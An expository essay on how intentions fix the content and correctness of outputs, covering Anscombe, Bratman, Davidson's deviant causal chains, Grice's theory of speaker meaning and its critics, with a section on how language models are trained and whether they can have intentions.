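# How an agent's intentions fix the content of its outputs, and whether artificial systems can have such intentions

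## Intentions, content and outputs

An intention is a state that commits an agent to bringing something about and guides the agent's conduct until the agent succeeds or gives up. Intentions shape what people make and say, and many philosophers hold that they also help determine what those products mean. People routinely appeal to intentions when judging whether a product came out right. The subject belongs to the philosophy of action, mind and language. It now also covers language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people disagree about whether their fluent text means anything by itself and whether any intention lies behind it.

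A man sees that the milk is running out and writes "milk" on a shopping list. He wants a reminder, and that desire partly explains the mark. The mark is about milk, although it is only ink and looks nothing like milk. He could also have made a mistake, by writing another word or by writing "milk" too badly to read in the shop. We can ask why the mark came out as it did, what makes it about milk, and what would count as getting it wrong. The same questions apply to a promise, a map, a hammer, the shutting of a door, or a paragraph from a chatbot. All of these are outputs, which are things that an agent or system produces and that somebody can judge against an aim.

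### Intention and intentionality

Beginners often confuse intentions with *intentionality*, the philosophical term for aboutness, the property of representing something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives as examples of things that have it a person's name, a belief about the weather in South Bend, the blue stripe that stands for a river on a map, and the needle of a car's fuel gauge. None of these is an intention. The man's intention to buy milk also has intentionality, since it is about buying milk. So does his belief that the milk is running out, but that belief doesn't commit him to doing anything.

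The words "intention" and "intentionality" are alike because of their Latin origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry traces the latter term to a picture of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, loves and hatreds all have targets in this sense. Intentions differ in their role in bringing about actions. Speaks calls the confusion between intentions and intentionality purely terminological, and adds that intentions are no more essential to intentionality than beliefs are. This leaves open the contested question of whether intentions explain what *words* are about.

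The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three things that the word "intention" covers, and the shopping list example includes all of them: the man intends to buy milk tomorrow, he writes with the further intention of reminding himself, and he writes the word intentionally. Most philosophers of action now try to explain the other two in terms of the first, the state of intending to do something. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) founded the modern field, resist this and treat intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it. On either view, an intention involves a commitment that a desire lacks, a point that the philosopher Michael Bratman emphasized. The man may want cake far more than milk, but he doesn't intend to buy cake until he settles on doing so.

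### Content and direction of fit

The content of a state or output is what it represents, such as that it is raining, or that the door be shut. Two phrases or thoughts can apply to exactly the same things but differ in content. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are an example, because every creature with one of these organs also has the other. A state can also have content when nothing in the world matches it. A person can want a two-ton diamond even if none ever exists. Intentions depend on this, because what somebody intends has usually not happened yet.

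A state or output with content has conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be the case for it to be true, fulfilled or obeyed. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is true if there is milk in the fridge. An order to shut the door is obeyed if the hearer shuts it. The conditions for fulfilling an intention usually include the agent's own action. If a man intends to buy milk and a neighbour leaves a pint on his doorstep, he has the milk he wanted, but he has not carried out his intention to *buy* it.

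Beliefs and intentions can both fail to match the world, but they fail in different ways, which philosophers call a difference in direction of fit. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), John Searle explains it with an example from Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread", while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the door, their lists are identical. If the shopper in fact took pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his mistake by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops" on his list. The shopper can't correct his own mistake that way and has to go back for the bacon.

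The detective's list is supposed to match the world, as are beliefs, statements and descriptions. The shopper's list is like an intention, an order or a promise, in that the world is supposed to come to match it. The two lists contain the same words, so nobody could tell from the words alone which is a record and which is an instruction. That depends on what each list is for. Similarly, when we don't know how an output came about, a line of text that reads "delete the old files" might be an order, a plan, or a report of what somebody else ordered.

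Searle adds that a person who promises to do something expresses an intention to do it, even if they are lying and have no such intention. A sentence that begins "I will" is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that anyone intends anything.

### Three jobs for an intention

An intention can affect an output in three separate ways. When a man makes a pen mark to remind himself about milk, his intention can cause the mark by leading him to move the pen. It can fix the mark's content, if the mark is about milk because he had milk in mind. It can also set the standard for success, so that one result counts as right and another as a mistake. In a simple case one intention does all three, which makes it easy to overlook that these effects are separate.

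How intentions set the standard for correctness is easiest to see in a machine. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a soft-drink machine, built in the United States, that goes into a certain internal state when somebody inserts a quarter. Sometimes a worthless metal slug puts it into the same state, through the same sort of physical process. They argue that this counts as an error only because the people who design, own and use the machine share the intention that it detect quarters, rather than quarters-or-slugs. They then imagine the machine being sent to Panama, where the quarter-balboa was struck on the same metal blanks and the machine cannot tell the two coins apart. Because the new owners want balboas, an American quarter now counts as a slug, even though the builders intended the machine to accept quarters and nothing inside it has changed.

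A slip of the pen shows that an intention can do some of these jobs without doing the others. Suppose the man's daughter is talking about mint tea while he writes his list, and he writes "mint" when he intended to write "milk". His intention explains why he picked up the pen and added a word, but the talk of tea explains the last two letters. Nor does his intention seem to give the written word its meaning, because "mint" means mint in English whatever he had in mind. But the intention still sets the standard that makes the word a mistake, since a neighbour who wanted mint and wrote the same word would have made no mistake.

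Now his wife takes the list to the shop and comes home with mint. She did what the list asked, and he still has no milk. Did the list mean mint or milk? The usual answer is to distinguish two kinds of meaning. Sentence meaning is what the words mean in the public language, and speaker meaning is what a speaker means by producing them on an occasion. They part company in ordinary talk as well as in slips. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* entry, someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?" The words ask about an ability, and the speaker means that the hearer should pass the salt. The list has a public meaning, mint, and the man meant milk by it. (Paul Grice, whose work dominates the field, took speaker meaning to be the more basic of the two.)

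Conversely, an intention can be satisfied without causing the outcome that satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it only because they forget about it. So an output that matches an intention doesn't prove that the intention produced it. This is a problem for anyone who tries to infer a person's or a machine's intentions from results.

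Dennett and Haugeland ask what makes a row of ink marks about Napoleon. The answer they report is that the marks form a sentence in a language whose users have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate about him. A thing has *derived* intentionality if it is about something only because of the states of those who make, use or interpret it. Shopping lists, maps and fuel gauges are the standard examples. A thing has *original* intentionality if it is about something without getting this from the states of some other thing. The man's thought that the milk is running out seems to have original intentionality, since nobody has to read or interpret the thought for it to be about milk, but some philosophers, including Dennett, deny that even thoughts have it.

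### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, which is a set of simple calculating units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first *pretrain* it on a vast body of text and code. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Given "To be or not to", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, it might give "be" the highest probability. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, does not follow instructions. Developers then train the model to follow them, first on sample requests with good answers and then on people's preferences between pairs of its own answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026)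 notes that, at this second stage, a small network that predicts human preferences judges the answers more often than a person does. Developers also train the model on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing code that passes tests. To produce text, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, and software picks one (usually by a weighted random draw, called sampling), adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The same loop can drive an *agent*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Other software treats parts of the model's output as commands to tools, for instance to search the web or edit a file, and returns the results to the model as text.

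Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that a language model can't reason, let alone mean or intend anything, because it only predicts tokens. They reject the inference for two reasons. First, later training optimises the model for things other than predicting text. Second, the objective used to train a system isn't a complete description of what the system does. A network trained only on next-token prediction may learn to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems, even though no one trained it for those tasks in particular.

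Finding out what the network does then requires studying the network itself. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is", and it could do this by tracking the true subject or by using some simpler shortcut. In work that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its verb agreement got worse. This is good evidence that the model uses that information, and researchers could not have learned this from the training objective alone.

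The objective and the training data are still relevant. We can prove from complexity theory, without training a network, that its design rules out certain computations. A model's success can also have a mundane explanation, as when it suggests plausible chess moves because its training text may have included thousands of chess games. Rejecting the redescription fallacy removes one bad argument against crediting models with reasoning or intentions, but we still need positive arguments for doing so.

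Direction of fit can lead to the same error. In pretraining, when the prediction and the text disagree, the algorithm changes the weights and leaves the text alone, as in the detective's case. When a program checks whether code passes its tests, the aim stays fixed and the performance has to improve, as in the shopper's case. This difference doesn't show that pretraining gives a model something like beliefs, or that training on tasks adds something like intentions. In both cases the developers chose the standard, much as the owners did for the drinks machine, and a system can learn to meet somebody else's standard without having intentions of its own.

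## How an intention guides what is made, and when the result realises it

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to build a chair for her son's birthday on Saturday. She has no drawing or wood yet, and she hasn't decided which joints to use. By Saturday, she has to turn her decision into specific cuts in specific pieces of oak.

### Plans

The usual account of how this happens is Bratman's (1987) planning theory, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. On Monday the woman's plan contains little more than an end and a date. She would be silly to settle more, since she doesn't know what wood the timber yard has. She fills in the rest as she goes, by reasoning from ends to means. A chair needs wood, so she has to get to the yard, and the yard shuts at noon on Wednesday, so she has to go before work.

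Her plan also rules out other options. If she believes she can't both build the chair and spend Thursday and Friday at the coast, she won't seriously consider the coast while she intends to build the chair. Nor does she reopen the question every morning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of commitment lets people decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think or will think badly, carry through projects that take days or years, and coordinate with others. The woman's husband, for instance, needn't buy a present. The commitment isn't absolute, and she ought to think again if the boy turns out to want a bicycle, but she would never finish the chair if she reconsidered at every step.

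A desire commits a person to much less than an intention does. The woman can reasonably want both the chair and the coast while knowing that she can't have both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. Wanting a chair, even badly, also doesn't commit her to finding out when the timber yard shuts.

Bratman himself argues that people can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. A player might throw balls at two targets at once, one with each hand, knowing that a hit on either makes the other drop out of reach. If she hits the left target, she surely hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit it, she must also have intended to hit the right one, since she treated them alike. She would then have intended two things that she knew she couldn't both do. Bratman concludes that she intended only to *try* for each. Some critics say instead that she did intend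 both hits, and that the rule against inconsistent intentions has exceptions.

Bratman denies that a decision works by adding a reason to do what was decided, because a foolish decision could then help justify itself. His original account of why the woman should do what her plan demands was that the habit of doing so is beneficial in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presses a dilemma against this answer. Either the value of the habit passes down to each act that comes from it, and foolish decisions still justify themselves, or it doesn't, and people have good reason to keep up an irrational habit. Bratman later put more weight on the value of governing oneself, and philosophers still argue about whether that helps. Their argument concerns why planners *ought* to be consistent and persistent. Both sides can accept that people mostly are, and that this is how a decision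 to make a chair leads to a finished chair.

Intentions also differ from predictions, though "I'm going to build a chair" has the same grammar as "I'm going to be sick." Anscombe distinguishes them by how the speaker would justify them. The woman would justify the first by explaining what is good about giving her son a chair, and the second by citing evidence, such as the oysters she ate.

Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something includes predicting that one will do it. Grice thought that, strictly speaking, it does. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, quotes a dialogue of Grice's in which a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then mentions that he may be in prison by then. His friend protests that he should have said so at first. Davidson thinks the exchange is odd because announcing an intention entitles the hearer to count on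 the speaker, but it doesn't follow that a person who intends to act must believe that he will. Forgetfulness seems to support this view, since a man can intend to post his bills on the way to work without believing that he will. On David Velleman's early theory, intentions are expectations that people are motivated to fulfil. Bratman objected that such a motive should draw people just as strongly towards tripping over a step whenever they expected to trip.

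### From deciding to moving

Sooner or later the woman has to pick up the saw. Searle distinguishes the *prior intention* that a person has beforehand from the *intention in action* that a person has while acting. The University of Western Ontario's *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on his theory, gives the contents of both for raising an arm:

- Prior intention: that I raise my arm, and that this prior intention causes me to raise it.
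- Intention in action: that my arm goes up, and that this intention in action causes it to go up.

For Searle, a prior intention represents a whole action, such as raising one's arm, while an intention in action represents only the arm's movement. The action consists of the intention in action plus the movement. The nearest ordinary word for an intention in action is "trying". When somebody at a meeting decides to vote yes and then raises an arm to vote, deliberation causes the prior intention, which causes the trying, which causes the arm to rise. Somebody who waves to a friend on the spur of the moment has an intention in action but no prior intention.

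Searle finds gaps in this chain. The voter may have excellent reasons and still not decide, or decide and never lift his arm. Longer jobs have a further gap because the woman has to keep trying, and she can give up after finishing three legs.

Both contents include the intention's own causal role. Suppose the voter means to raise his arm, but his neighbour grabs it and lifts it before he can. His arm is where he wanted it, but on Searle's account he hasn't carried out his intention, because the intention didn't cause the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, counts an intention as fulfilled even when it didn't bring about the result, as with the forgotten breakfast. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the world can end up as somebody intended without the intention having caused it. When we judge what people make, we usually care both whether the result matches the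 intention and whether the intention caused it, and an output *realises* an intention only if it came about through that intention.

Some philosophers accept that an intention must cause its result but doubt that this requirement is part of the intention's content. A toddler who reaches for a biscuit presumably intends to get it, but she is unlikely to be thinking about the causal powers of her own intention. This hardly matters for products, because we can require that the intention cause the result whether or not the intention represents itself as doing so.

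### Knowing what one is making

The woman marks a back leg at 44 centimetres but saws it at 43. Like Anscombe's shopper, she has made a mistake in performance, whereas the detective's mistake was in the record. If she crosses out 44 and writes 43, she has decided on a different chair, but the cut was still wrong when she made it.

Anscombe thought that a similar contrast applies to knowledge. The detective learns what is in the basket by observing it. Someone who directs a building project without seeing it can also know what the builders are doing, but this knowledge comes from giving the orders. Anscombe called it *practical knowledge* and, following Thomas Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands".

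Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* explains how an intention guides what is made with the example of a cook called Vashti. Asked why she is moving her hand, she can answer that she is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her answers put her movements into an order of means and ends, and without such an order she would not be making breakfast. On this reading, her knowledge is a cause in the Aristotelian sense that it gives the action its form, rather than setting it off. Schwenkler thinks this account needs a supplement, because Vashti also uses her knowledge to keep what she is doing in line with what she means to do.

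Such knowledge can come before the action. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead 2009) gives the example of a teacher who has planned what to write on the board and knows what she is going to write before any feedback from her hand reaches her brain. She knows it under a broad description and may have no idea which muscles she will use.

Anscombe herself raised the problem of what happens to practical knowledge when the chalk breaks or the builders ignore their orders, and her readers disagree about how she meant to solve it. Many take her to mean that practical knowledge is in some way independent of what actually happens. Özaltun thinks this is a misreading and that Anscombe meant practical knowledge to be knowledge of what happens.

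The best-known objection to Anscombe is Davidson's example of a man making copies with carbon paper, an inked sheet placed between pages so that the pressure of the pen copies the writing onto the page below. The man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible copies at once, but he neither knows nor is confident that he is succeeding. Davidson holds that if the copies are in fact coming out, the man is certainly making them intentionally. That would refute the knowledge thesis, which Kirley (2022) sets out in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* and which says that people can't do anything intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

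One reply is that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies. Davidson finds this reply forced. It also has the odd implication that the man has done everything he intended even if all ten sheets come out blank.

Followers of Anscombe prefer to say that he does know. It can be true that a woman is crossing the road even if a car then hits her halfway. In the same way, it can be true that the man is making ten copies, and he can know it, while the tenth sheet is still blank. This view would also help with the worry that during the action there is no fact yet about whether it will succeed, and so nothing for the agent to know. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, considers this worry more powerful than Davidson's. But the view has a serious drawback, which is that the man now knows only that a project is under way. He still doesn't know whether he will end up with the ten legible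 copies he wants.

Schwenkler concedes that people can do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them, but he keeps Anscombe's idea that practical knowledge, when people have it, helps to produce what it is about. This seems right, and it puts Anscombe closer to Davidson, her critic, than the standard story suggests. Davidson required that agents know what they are doing under *some* description, and the copier meets this requirement because he knows that he is writing and pressing hard. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, also finds a subtler view of the agent's awareness in Davidson's early papers than most readers have found there. In any case, the ten copies can realise the man's intention before he lifts the top sheet, whatever he believes about them.

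### Match, cause and route

An output realises an intention if it matches what the agent intended and the intention helped to cause it in the right way. This holds for actions, tools and texts, although speakers also have intentions about their hearers. Most of the difficulty lies in saying what counts as "in the right way". The phrase comes from Davidson's account of acting with an intention, which he himself called incomplete and unsatisfactory.

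Whether a result matches an intention depends on how the agent conceived of the result. In one of Davidson's examples, a traveller who means to fly to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. By boarding it, he carries out his intention to board the plane marked "London" but not his intention to board a plane headed for England.

A result can also match an agent's intention without having the right cause. In Davidson's example, a cook wants a tastier stew and believes that sage would improve it, but she adds sage thinking it is parsley. The stew now contains what she thought it should, but her belief about sage played no part in her adding it.

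A result can match what an agent wanted, and happen because the agent wanted it, without the agent bringing it about intentionally. Philosophers call the route from the desire to the result in such cases a *deviant causal chain*. In 1966 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. The desire agitates him so much that he can't drive properly, and he fatally runs over a man in the street who turns out to be his uncle. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and knowledge unnerve him so much that his grip loosens.

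Strictly speaking, these two men have only desires, and Davidson says that the climber may never have chosen to let go. But the same problem arises with full intentions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. The causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a gunman's bullet goes nowhere near the person he wants to kill, but the noise panics some wild pigs, which trample that person to death.

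The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a repair that deals with the pigs. The result has to come about by roughly the route that the agent had worked out, and the gunman's reasoning went from trigger to bullet to wound to death. This fits well with the idea that intentions are plans, but plans are partial. The woman's plan doesn't specify the order in which she will sand the legs, yet she still makes the chair intentionally. It's hard to see how anyone could replace "roughly" with an exact limit on how far the actual route can stray from the plan. Davidson wasn't sure whether this problem had a solution, but he thought the climber's case insurmountable, because there the trouble lies between the man's mind and his hand, where people don't normally plan the route.

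Searle's distinction helps explain why the nervous signaller didn't carry out his prior intention. He intended to perform an action, which includes trying, but his hand shook without his trying to shake it. This explanation doesn't cover a case in which he does start trying to shake his hand, the trying makes him nervous, and his nervousness makes his hand shake.

Magill argues in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* that the immediate cause of the climber's loosened grip is his awareness of what he has in mind, not the intention itself. This describes the climber well, but a general rule can't require that nothing come between an intention and a movement, because nerve signals and muscle contractions always do. The rule would have to specify which intermediaries are harmless.

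A more promising repair requires the intention to sustain and correct the movement for as long as it lasts. Somebody who shakes on purpose can shake harder if his confederate isn't looking, and stop when the confederate nods. A nervous man doesn't have that kind of control over his shaking. Similarly, when the woman's saw drifts off the pencil line, she sees it and brings the saw back because she intends a straight cut. Several philosophers add that such guidance also exists outside intentional action, so it can help to explain intentional action without presupposing it.

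Guidance also has limits. A shooter can't guide a bullet once it leaves the barrel, and a twitch of the finger is over before anyone can correct it. The guidance must also come from the intention in the right way, since we can imagine an intention that sets off some automatic steadying reflex. We therefore still have to explain what the right way is, now for the link between the intention and the guidance. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends Davidson's own conclusion that attempts to specify the right sort of causal history are hopeless and even harmful. Anscombe went further and denied that the relation between an intention and its execution is this kind of causal relation.

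They may well be right that no definition will be found, but we can still judge cases without one. Guidance covers what happens from the decision to the end of the movement, and the plan covers what happens after that. Using both, we can reach sensible verdicts on the nephew, the climber, the signaller and the pigs.

They work less well in cases of luck. Someone rolls a die, intending to get a six, and gets one. The result matches her intention, her intention caused the roll, she guided her hand, and everything went according to plan. But few people would say that she rolled a six intentionally. Her intention explains why she rolled the die but not why it came up six, because an intention to roll a two would have led to the same roll. The carbon copier may need some luck as well, but he presses hard because he wants the tenth sheet to be legible, and pressing hard makes it more legible. So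 an intention should make a difference to the feature it is about. How much difference it makes is a matter of degree, and skill increases it. This may be why some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, appeal to know-how to explain why people get credit for carrying out their intentions.

### Side effects

People do not intend most of what they bring about. In an example from Davidson, a man moves his finger, which flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler. Davidson counts alerting the prowler among the things the man did, even if the man did not know anyone was there.

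Effects that the agent foresees are more difficult. Anscombe describes a man who pumps water into a house's supply, knowing that somebody has poisoned it. He says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She holds that this kind of answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he poisons the household intentionally, but without intending to. The dispute is therefore over the word "intentionally", since he doesn't intend the deaths on either view.

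The planning theory offers a way to check. If the poison ran out, a man who intended to kill the household would have to look for more, or think of another method. The man who is only doing his job would carry on pumping. This test relies on what he would do and doesn't depend on taking his word for it, which is an advantage, because people can lie about their intentions or deceive themselves. (It doesn't excuse him, of course. He knowingly poisoned a family.)

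The woman also knows that sawing will cover the garage floor in dust. Her intention causes both the dust and the chair, and both are equally her doing. But she doesn't adjust her sawing to produce the right amount of dust, and no amount would count as a success or a failure.

### A chair that wobbles

Suppose a woman intends to build a steady chair by Saturday, and by then she has built one that wobbles. She still made a chair intentionally. She has realised her intention to build a chair by Saturday, but not her intention to build a steady one. Similarly, Davidson points out that a miscalculation is a calculation and a misreading is a reading, though each falls short of what the person intended.

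What kind of mistake she made depends on how the chair came about. If she marked 44 centimetres but sawed at 43, she made a mistake in performance. If she sawed exactly where her drawing showed, but the drawing was wrong, she did what she intended and was mistaken about what would make a steady chair. Anscombe's rule about performance leaves out this second kind of mistake. Nobody could tell which mistake she had made by looking at the leg. If a prop-maker had built an identical chair for a clown to fall off, the wobble wouldn't be a mistake.

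A steady chair wouldn't prove that she had realised her intention either. Suppose one leg is short, but the kitchen floor happens to rise by a centimetre under it. The chair stands firm only until somebody moves it, and her intention doesn't explain why it stood firm. Or suppose all four legs are the right length, but one is loose in its joint. The wobble upsets her so much that she kicks the chair, and the kick happens to drive the leg into place. The chair is now steady for good because she wanted it to be, but her desire produced this result in a way more like the climber's than a carpenter's. If she had noticed the loose joint and tapped the leg in with a mallet, checking after every tap, the same result would have realised her intention.

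## How a speaker's intentions fix what is said and meant

The woman could finish her chair without anyone else knowing what she was doing, but speaking usually depends on another person. If she tells her husband that the timber yard shuts at noon, she may pronounce every word as she meant to and still fail to communicate, because he may think she is reading a notice aloud. For her to succeed, he normally has to recognize that she wants to tell him this. Paul Grice based his theory of speaker meaning on this fact, and most later theorists either repair his theory or react against it.

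### Grice's analysis

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". A child's spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the child doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But the rings mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are empty seats. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice calls the rings' kind of meaning *non-natural*. Statements, requests and shopping lists have it too, which is why they can be wrong.

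Grice rejects the idea that causes and effects alone can explain this kind of meaning. He considers a theory from C. L. Stevenson, on which a sign has a meaning if people tend to produce it when they have a certain belief, and others tend to acquire that belief when they perceive it. But people about to go to a dance tend to put on tail coats, and anyone who sees them do so will tend to conclude that they are going to a dance, even though they don't mean anything by putting on the coats. Stevenson had added that the tendencies must come from conditioning that goes with using the sign "in communication", but that assumes what he wanted to explain.

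Grice's own proposal is that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends

1. to produce some response in an audience, such as a belief or an action,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that this recognition be at least part of the audience's reason for responding.

What a speaker means by an utterance depends on the response they intend it to produce, such as the belief that the yard shuts at noon. An utterance here can be a gesture or a drawing as well as a sentence. Philosophers now call the set of intentions involved a *communicative intention*.

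Wanting to produce a belief in an audience isn't enough to mean something, so Grice adds that the speaker must also want the audience to recognise that intention. For example, somebody might leave another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect the handkerchief's owner. This person isn't telling the detective anything, and the plan will fail if the detective guesses that somebody planted the handkerchief.

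Grice thinks that wanting someone to believe something, and wanting them to recognize that you want this, is still not enough for telling them it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and presumably wants her to see that he wants this. But she would believe it whatever she thought about his intentions, because she is looking at the head. Similarly, a child who feels faint may let its mother see how pale it is, in the hope that she will help. Grice holds that Herod and the child openly let somebody know something, but do not *tell* them it.

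He explains the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. He imagines showing a Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, and then imagines drawing the same scene and showing him that. Grice says that he would mean something by the drawing but not by the photograph. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing proves nothing by itself, since Grice might have been doodling, and it gives Mr X a reason to suspect his wife only if he takes Grice to be trying to inform him. Bennett (1991), in *How do Gestures Succeed?*, says that the drawing is *intention-dependent evidence*, and that offering such evidence is what distinguishes meaning something from other ways of producing beliefs. (The Open University points out that Grice was writing before people commonly manipulated photographs. A suspicious husband today might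 want to know who was showing him the picture and why, which makes the photograph a little more like the drawing.)

The contrast also applies to getting people to act. Grice could get a miser to leave the room by throwing a pound note out of the window or by pointing to the door. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. Pointing and waving work because the miser and the driver understand what somebody wants them to do. The pound note would work even if the miser had no idea that Grice wanted him to leave.

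The audience's recognition of the speaker's intention also has to be a reason for the response, not merely a cause of it. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he hears a certain grunt and realises that the grunter wants him to blush. Grice thinks the grunt means nothing, because the man can't control his blushing.

Speakers often want more than the response that fixes their meaning. The woman may tell her husband when the yard shuts to get him to lend her the car. If she relies on the information to persuade him, Grice's analysis implies that she means only that the yard shuts at noon, not that he should lend her the car.

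Grice thought that people rarely spell out their intentions to themselves, in speech or in anything else they do, and he disclaimed any wish to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He also thought that we work out intentions in speech the same way we work out intentions in other actions. We assume that people intend what their words or actions normally achieve unless we have reason to think otherwise, and we use the context to settle doubts. When a man calls for a pump at a fire, for example, we can tell from the context that he doesn't want a bicycle pump. This seems a fair reply to the objection that the account is too elaborate for somebody asking for the salt. The cook Vashti also has a plan for her soufflé, though she doesn't recite it while she cracks the eggs.

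Not everybody agrees with Grice about Herod, and his third requirement, that recognition be a reason, has other problems. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, credits Searle and Stephen Schiffer with showing that speakers can mean something without meeting this requirement, for instance when they remind somebody of something or argue for it. A teacher who proves a theorem wants her pupils to accept it because of the proof, not because she evidently wants them to, but she surely means the theorem when she states it. The requirement therefore works better as an account of telling people things, where they have to take the speaker's word, than as an account of meaning in general.

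### Hidden intentions

In 1964 the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that a person can meet all three requirements without trying to communicate. Here is his abstract case with details added. A woman wants her neighbour to believe that a fox has been around, so she scatters feathers by the henhouse. He is watching from his window, and she knows this, but he doesn't know that she knows. She expects him to see that she planted the feathers, to conclude that she wants him to believe in the fox, and to reason that she wouldn't want this unless there was a fox.

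The woman intends her neighbour to form a belief about the fox, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief because he recognises it. But she isn't telling him about the fox, since he thinks he has caught her doing something in secret. To exclude such cases, Strawson added a fourth intention, that the audience recognise the speaker's intention to have the first intention recognised. The woman lacks this fourth intention because she wants her neighbour to think that she hopes to fool him with the feathers.

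Strawson suspected that the fourth intention might not be enough, and Schiffer showed how to build a more complicated case in which the speaker has it but hides a further intention. If we add a fifth intention, another such case can be built. In *Meaning* (1972), Schiffer tried to stop the regress with *mutual knowledge*. Two people who face each other across a table with a lit candle on it both know that the candle is there. Each also knows that the other knows this, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. They don't have to think infinitely many thoughts, because each can work out any step in the series from the fact that they are both looking at the candle and at each other. Schiffer proposed that speakers must intend their intentions to become mutual knowledge in this way. The woman with the feathers doesn't meet this condition, because she wants the series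 to stop early.

This deals with the counterexamples but makes the analysis very complicated. Bennett complains that definitions like Schiffer's are "too heavy to lift". Grice later suggested a simpler approach that rules out any speaker who wants the audience to be mistaken about how it is supposed to reach its conclusion. People who communicate do so openly, and a ban on this kind of concealment seems to capture that better than an endless list of things they must intend.

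### Speaking to nobody

Grice's requirements also leave out many people who mean something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a pupil who writes in an exam that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815. He can't be trying to make the examiner believe it, because he knows she already does. An announcer at a railway station may read out the departure times without caring whether any passenger believes them. People also mean things when they write diaries or practise speeches in empty rooms.

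The exam case is fairly easy to handle: we can say that the pupil intends the examiner to believe that the pupil believes the answer. Recanati thinks such repairs don't go far enough, because a speaker can assert something even when speaker and hearer both know that it is false, and know that they both know. Such a speaker can't be hoping to convince anybody, even about the speaker's own beliefs. Recanati concludes that communication doesn't require an intention to produce a belief or an action. He also drops the requirement about reasons, since it presupposes such an intention. He considers replacing both with an intention to give the hearer *some* reason to believe something, in a sense weak enough that the speaker may expect, or even want, the hearer to reject it.

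But a speaker with no hearer can't be trying to give a hearer reasons. In a comic strip that Bennett describes, Andy Capp looks round a bar that is empty except for a dozing barman, shouts "Drinks all round!" and then tells the reader he has always wanted to say that. He means something by the words, and he says them only because nobody will accept the offer.

In response, Bennett stops looking for conditions that every case of meaning must meet. He treats Grice's analysis as a "base-camp" that covers a large and central group of cases, and explains the others by starting from it. Once people have a language, they can use its sentences for many things besides informing each other. Andy Capp means an offer of drinks because a full explanation of why he chose that sentence would mention his belief that it is conventionally an offer of drinks. The same account applies to the diarist and the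 announcer.

Bennett admits that this treatment doesn't work for one kind of case, which he doesn't know how to explain. A man alone in his study remembers a stupid remark he made to a colleague and draws his finger across his wrist, meaning roughly that he could kill himself. He has no audience and perhaps no convention to rely on, but he seems to mean something.

### The captured soldier

Bennett uses convention to explain the exceptions, but Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, thought it belonged in the definition of meaning. He imagines an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to think he is a German officer so that they will let him go, but the only German he knows is a line from a poem he learned at school. He says to them, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" ("Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?"),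 hoping they know too little German to recognize the deception.

He intends them to believe that he is a German officer, and to believe it because they recognise that he is trying to tell them so. On Grice's analysis, it seems, he means that he is a German officer. Searle finds this plainly false, because the words are about lemon trees. He concludes that what speakers can mean depends partly on what they say. He adds that speakers who use words literally intend the hearer to recognise their intention *because* the rules of the language connect those words with that effect.

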